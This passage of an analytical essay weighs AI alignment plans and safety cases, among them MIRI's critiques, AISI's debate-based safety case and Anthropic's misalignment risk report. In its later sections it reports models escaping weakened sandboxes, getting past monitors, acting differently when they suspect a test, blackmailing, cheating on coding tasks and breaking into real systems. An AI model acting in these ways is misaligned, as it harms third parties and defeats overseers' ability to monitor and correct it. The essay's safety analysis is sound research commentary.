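Wentworth's own programme, natural abstractions, starts from the guess that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at many of the same ones. If so, a researcher who understood the common format of concepts could find a chosen concept inside an AI, and perhaps direct the AI at it. Soares thinks the guess is wrong in the relevant respect. He still praises the plan, because its success would let researchers keep identifying a concept even as the AI's picture of the world changed, which is the first step in directing an AI at anything.

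The imaginary Wentworth in the dialogue admits to spending most of his time on a description of human values. The real Wentworth said this was false. He was studying how minds represent abstractions, and wanted claims he could test on many existing systems and theorems that would extend those claims to new kinds of system.

Soares also supports interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, but he thinks it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions:

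- the tools still work on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn;
- the AI happens to have a design that lets people aim it at a concept of their choosing;
- the tools give a deep enough understanding to do the aiming.

Soares doubts all three, though he rates this route as slightly more plausible than natural abstractions. In 2022 he complained that researchers had set themselves much easier targets. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, whom Soares had treated as the representative of interpretability research, announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more pragmatic goals. This partly supports Soares's forecast about the field, though a team may drop an ambitious goal because a modest one does more good.

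### Learning from small systems

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman asked Soares to use their own words, so their section is the only real exchange in the post. They work on concept extrapolation, which tries to make an AI's goals change correctly when its understanding of the world changes. Their test case was an image classifier trained on labelled pictures of faces, each with a word written across it that always matches the expression. The classifier could therefore be learning either the expression or the word. It then gets unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". A good system detects that either feature could explain its labels, and keeps both as candidates for what its makers wanted.

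Soares thought this a sensible minor tool, but could not see how it would keep a very capable AI directed at anything. His colleague Rob Bensinger said that making an image classifier cautious and making an AGI safe were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Gorman answered that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so researchers have to study a smaller version of the problem now, and she hoped some methods would carry over. Armstrong said that after many years he was making less and less progress with philosophy and mathematics, and that even the toy experiments had improved his theory.

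In a later comment he complained that Soares had focused on the least important part, asking people for labels. The main aim was for an AI to generate several extensions of its goal, at least one of which humans could survive, and then to choose well among them. This describes what has to happen but doesn't support the step from pictures to an AGI, where developers would need a reason to believe that the list contained a survivable goal.

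### What the tally counts

In a footnote, Soares sorts the plans by how much they would help:

- about three approaches supported by MIRI attack part of the hard problem;
- one other, natural abstractions, could help if it did far better than he expects, and very ambitious interpretability might make a second;
- two, concept extrapolation and ordinary interpretability, might add a little safety if something else solved the core problem;
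- nine or more assume the problem away or try to avoid it.

Truthful AI and ELK are in the last group, as is Vivek Hebbar's argument that every training step that makes an AI more capable can also teach it what people value. Soares replies that many of the AI's gains in capability will not come from training steps. As Soares reports it, Evan Hubinger's plan was to find a training method that produces capable, aligned AIs and then publish it, since nobody wants a misaligned AI. Soares says this plan assumes the problem is already solved and adds the task of making the solution popular.

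Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expects the services to be either too weak to matter or strong enough that one of them contains the whole alignment problem. A commenter accused MIRI of misrepresenting Drexler for years, and argued that separate parts are easier to watch, just as three people who must do all their plotting in a chat channel you can read are easier to catch than one person thinking alone.

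The size of the last group depends on whether the sharp left turn is real. Rohin Shah, one of two researchers whom Soares had portrayed in an imagined dialogue as trusting in clever training, said he mostly didn't work on that scenario because he thought it unlikely. His plan was to give human overseers as much power as possible to detect problems in an AI's behavior and reasoning. He agreed that this would do little against a sharp left turn unless it succeeded wildly. Richard Ngo, the other researcher in the dialogue, gave Soares's view roughly a 20% chance of being right.

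If there is an 80% chance that Soares is wrong, as Ngo estimates, a plan that is certain to fail if Soares is right can still meet Yudkowsky's threshold of a better than even chance of avoiding disaster. It would have to work more than 62.5% of the time if Soares is wrong, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Shah and Ngo would still have to justify a number that high, but they would not have to solve the sharp left turn.

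### A plan with a proof

In an August 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Cohen said he was baffled that hardly anyone there discussed an agent he had constructed. He could prove that, with one parameter set high enough, the agent would not try to kill everyone, and that it would eventually reach at least human-level intelligence. His description fits the agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) define in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

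The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable hypotheses, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy that does best in the worst of those cases:

chosen policy = the π that maximises [ the minimum, over the hypotheses kept, of expected reward under π ].

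Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A familiar policy earns 0.6 under all of them. A novel policy earns 0.9 under the first and third but only 0.1 under the second. An agent that maximised average reward would choose the novel policy, which averages about 0.84. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only the first hypothesis and also chooses the novel policy. With β at 0.95, it also considers the second, where the novel policy earns 0.1, so it stays with the familiar one.

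An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a person, choose its action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero, while the agent's expected reward comes to at least match the mentor's. Their safety theorem covers a very broad class of events that have never happened. For any event in that class, there is a setting of β at which the agent will never be the first to cause it, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers want. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event.

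This plan comes closest in form to what MIRI asks for of the plans here, because anyone can read its assumptions and dispute them. One assumption is that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. A set of hypotheses wide enough to make that very likely requires calculations that nobody can carry out. The theorem also doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor, or harms that have a precedent. Cohen regards the remaining gaps as problems of computer science, not philosophy. But companies build AI by training neural networks, and the proof gives no reason to think a trained network would reason like this agent.

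### MIRI's own attempts

MIRI has no plan that meets its demand either. Point 23 of *AGI Ruin* reports that the institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. Suppose, for example, that an agent values finishing its task at 10. If it values being shut down at 5, it has a reason to stop people reaching the off switch. If it values shutdown at 15, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If it values both at exactly 10, it has neither motive, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any AI it creates.

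Soares spent a few years on the wider problem himself and says he "wasn't all that good at it". He puts MIRI-supported researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant in his top group. He acknowledges that this is no coincidence, since MIRI funds or offers to fund most of the people whose work he rates that highly. He expected such work to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. In 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

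These failures do not make the demand unfair, since a doctor with no cure can still see that a proposed cure lacks evidence. But the failures do weaken any suggestion that MIRI is known to have chosen the productive problems to work on, and they are modest evidence that alignment is hard.

In 2022 Soares also dismissed Andrew Critch's hope that AI companies and governments would agree to slow down and take care. He said that "ship sailed" in about 2015. A later commenter thought events since then should count in Critch's favour, though not enough to make success likely. MIRI itself has moved towards Critch's side, as it now campaigns for an international halt.

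### Using AI to align AI

The most important company plan is to have AI do the alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but the idea persisted.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this plan in their 2025 book and distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, AIs of limited ability help people understand what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could be useful, but say that reading an AI's thoughts is not the same as knowing how to build one that thinks as its makers wish. In the strong version, an AI works out how to align a superintelligence. They answer that an AI clever enough to do this would already be too dangerous to trust, so its makers would need to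 have solved alignment first. They respond to Elon Musk's hope for a truth-seeking AI that finds humanity interesting much as Soares had responded to Truthful AI. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI that aim, and that an AI that had it might find better ways to pursue it than keeping people alive.

The reply to the strong version assumes that people would have to take the AI's work on trust. But some research, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce, and an untrustworthy AI could contribute that kind of work. Christiano relied on this point in his answer to *AGI Ruin*. A claim that a new training method will keep a superintelligence friendly is harder to check than a proof, because the people checking it would need to know which assumptions about the superintelligence were true. A company that relies on this plan therefore has to say which parts of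 the research it can check, and why those parts are enough.

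## Do today's tests and safety cases meet the demand?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI companies took an interest (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This is close to MIRI's demand, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

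One common notation for safety cases has three main parts. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence may be a test result, a proof or an expert analysis, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. The writer starts with a claim such as "this system will not cause unacceptable harm in this use" and divides it into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. The writer also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undo a step. Yudkowsky's exercise of writing down a safety-story had the same purpose. But a developer can lay out the whole structure and still lack good evidence to support it.

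### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a sketch of such a case, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that is somewhat better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. The danger it covers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

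People could not reliably check this agent's work, so the developers train it by debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. A simulated human judge rules only on the last small question, and both copies receive rewards according to the result. The case then makes four main claims:

1. training has brought both players close to equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently;
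2. players in that state give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases;
3. the fraction stays small in use, because training continues;
4. errors that rare cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims have the same form as Yudkowsky's unfinished argument about gradient descent. In his argument, Q is the region that training is supposed to reach, and P is the property that makes that region safe. Here, Q is the set of near-equilibria of the debate game, and P is a low error rate. The table lists what the argument requires. A "clean test" is one whose only evidence is that nothing bad turned up.

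| Assumption | Support | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium players can exist with realistic computing power | A proof for the chosen debate rules | Theory |
| Training has settled | Rewards have levelled off and answers look reasonable | Clean test |
| Ordinary training can find such players | A result about a simpler type of game | Weak theory |
| The main way training fails is that a player holds back | A hunch | Blank |
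| Neither player is holding back | No reliable method yet | Missing |
| Debate gives the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof | Theory |
| Examining every argument would yield the truth | Theoretical arguments and attempts to break them | Mostly theory |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, some with known answers | Clean test |
| The simulated judge copies people faithfully | Tests suggesting it lacks the skill to deceive | Clean test |
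| Small errors along the way do not change the final answer | None offered | Blank |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training, with checks on how it is set up | Theory and checks |
| Sabotage takes more bad actions than one run allows | Expert threat analysis and a calculation | Theory |

Level rewards do not by themselves show that training has settled. Rewards would also level off if either player, the prover or the estimator, were avoiding some strong strategy so that training would not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence that neither player is giving up reward. They suggest, for example, freezing the prover, training the estimator further, and checking whether the prover starts to lose. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

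The last row depends on the assumption that bad actions occur independently. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. Under that assumption, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that could save up its bad actions might take ten in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset, or that its copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

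The whole case also assumes low stakes, meaning that a small number of errors could not do great harm. Where one error could be fatal, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. MIRI worries about this situation, and Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in it. They hope that a contained early AGI could help with alignment research first, but the 2025 book rejects the strong version of that plan. Their sketch has the form MIRI wants and is honest about what is missing, including that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

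### OpenAI's containment and Anthropic's eight claims

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of defence: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

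Cutting off internet access removes an assumption, as hashing a password does. If the containment holds, OpenAI no longer has to predict what a half-trained model would do online. The 35-second stop is weaker because a person or monitor must first notice a problem. After release, customers want the model connected to other systems, so the argument depends more on alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that the company has invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess these from inside the company. Outside assessors can challenge a written assumption, but they may have no better way than OpenAI to show that it is true.

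Anthropic has gone further in arguing its case for particular models. In November 2026 it rated the misalignment risk from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", updating an assessment in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report had raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

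The report divides its case into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. Other claims concern misalignment that Anthropic knows about, misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and the safeguards that would limit the harm. If the third claim were false, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", according to the report. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the third claim.

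Anthropic gives four reasons to think misalignment is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. It says each reason makes misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start out even and each reason cuts them to a third. Four independent reasons would lower the chance from 50% to about 1%. If all four were really the same reason, the chance would be 25%.

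A model good at hiding its aims could undermine at least two of the reasons at once, because it could distort both the current assessment and past ones. The first claim is meant to rule out such a model, and so to show that the search would have found a problem. It is also the claim most vulnerable to progress in AI. The first limitation the report lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. The second is that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, which is similar to Soares's sharp left turn.

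Another gap, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, is that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a serious incident in AISI's tests when it published the report. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls Anthropic's judgments about small changes in risk "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether it crosses a line. Anthropic has given a fairly good positive argument for using particular models, but it has given none for a future model that could overpower its makers.

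### What a fall from 39% to 3.1% can show

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports one of the tests behind the rating. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5 in 39%.

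This test would almost certainly catch a model that behaves like Mythos 5, which would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of never trespassing over 20 independent scenarios. A clean result is much weaker evidence against a model that trespasses only when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

Mythos 5.2 may have kept the old habit and simply become better at recognising tests. That would explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% only if it held back in about 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have trespassed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a relevant Anthropic measure, in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treats a situation as a test, and a judge scores whether this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the measure's threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with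 36% for Opus 5.5.

If the 43% awareness rate also applied in the sandbox, and the model held back every time it was aware, that alone would have cut the old rate of 39% only to about 22%. So most of the improvement is probably real. This estimate is rough, because the audits were different tests and the tools may miss some awareness, but it is better than assuming recognition explains all of the fall or none of it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Such an estimate would be more useful than another count of how often the model is aware.

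Test results have overstated a safety improvement before. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, deliberative alignment training greatly reduced scheming in 2025, but some of the reduction came from models recognising that they were being evaluated.

### When a model suspects a test

AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is not evidence of bad intent, since an honest employee may also suspect that a strange request is a drill. In its published principles, Anthropic permits Claude to mention such a suspicion and asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

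The figure matters because it limits what good behaviour in the test can show. Suppose an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share r of cases, and otherwise passes one time in ten. Its chance of passing is then

r + (1 − r) × 0.1.

By the odds formula given earlier, a pass raises the chance of safety from 50% to 91% if r is zero, to 67% if r is 43%, and to only 51% if r is 96%. The 51% figure is the worst case, since considering a possibility does not mean believing it or acting on it.

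It also matters whether the model suspects a test during ordinary use. If it does, an unsafe model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will usually behave well with customers, at least until it can tell the difference. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated an AI company where models worked as research assistants and had chances to sabotage safety research. The four models they studied could not reliably distinguish transcripts of these simulations from real use. Those were older models, but the result shows that testers can make r smaller by making tests more realistic.

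A model can cause harm because it wrongly believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

AISI has also measured how well models can evade a monitor when researchers ask them to, whereas Anthropic's sandbox test examined what models choose to do. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the weakest simulated sandbox, with a monitor that saw only actions, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught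 nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The same study also reports on reasoning that a monitor cannot read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take at most six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but these results bear directly on the first claim in Anthropic's report and raise the chance that an unsafe model would pass.

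### Could any evidence count against MIRI?

Critics think MIRI has made its theory impossible to refute. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory of how training shapes motives should make testable predictions about today's models, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does not. They do not ask for an existing superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that weren't in its training, often giving it new tools, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everyone.

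Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in the online appendix to their 2025 book, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots driving users into delusion. They say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives" better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and human-like. This weakens the case for calling the drives "alien", but human-like motives are not necessarily safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, itself a criticism of MIRI, says that most people, even ethical ones, could not be trusted with unlimited power.

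The appendix also calls language models "noisy sources of evidence", because a model trained repeatedly to say it is friendly will say so whatever is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a co-worker who brings in cookies of planning to poison the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, but that does not make poison likely. They are right that counting possible goals does not show how likely each one is. The comparison is weaker as a defence of AI, because people know a great deal about co-workers, and nobody has trained the co-worker to hand out cookies under supervision.

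MIRI can consistently give more weight to failures than to friendly talk, because developers train against the failures. But it cannot count failures as evidence and ignore their absence. Suppose such failures are 90% likely if the theory of alien drives is true and 60% likely if the rival theory is true. Starting from even odds, seeing the failures raises the probability of the alien-drives theory to 60%. Not seeing them would have lowered it to 20%.

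Soares anticipated the charge in a footnote in 2022. He named in advance some results that he would not count against his view, such as a language model's skill at moral questions, so that he could point back to the post later. He admitted that his theory had an "inconvenient property": people sceptical of it would probably stay sceptical until too late, because most of the early warning evidence he expected had already appeared. He might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the idea of a sharp left turn, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without one, though he could only hope to recognise these thresholds when he saw them.

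The theory is falsifiable in principle, but Soares made it hard to falsify in practice. Models in 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, but nobody can say whether they have passed any of his ability thresholds because he never wrote them down. He deserves credit for saying in advance which results would not change his mind. A prediction with a stated level of ability would have been much more useful, and MIRI has little ground to refuse to give one, since it asks others to replace "too hard to guess" with a number.

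The critics also offer a positive argument. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers train an AI to do research tasks that take an expert 12 months, while they can still check that it follows instructions. They then ask it to build a successor they can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. No generation has to align anything much smarter than itself, and the effort available for oversight grows as the systems become more capable. A commenter objected that building the first trustworthy AI researcher would already solve most of the problem, pointing out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

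The plan at least states its assumptions, including that building a trustworthy 24-month system is a 12-month task and that little goes wrong at each handover. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of success, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to about 60%. Either success rate would meet Yudkowsky's threshold if somebody could justify the numbers. The post concludes only that MIRI's arguments are compatible with a probability of takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

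### Failures and their repair

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to claim that alignment is already solved. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, but knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

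Anthropic also searched its own records for similar cases. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the scan works, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would not reveal a model quietly doing bad research.

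Later events give some support to Barnett and colleagues, who expect a long middle stage in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over, and people can find and fix faults. Models broke into real systems, and their developers then investigated and retrained or contained them, which looks like that stage. The fall from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and the more capable Mythos 5.2 is also evidence against the idea that every repair fails as soon as a model improves.

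It is much weaker evidence about the sharp left turn. Soares predicted in 2022 that models would improve on alignment measures before the turn, so both sides expected roughly this result. Known faults led to real intrusions, which supports MIRI's weaker claim that developers do not yet have methods they can count on. The result also supports the critics' claim that developers can learn from failures and apply the lessons to the next model. Neither side has evidence from a model that could have prevented the repair.
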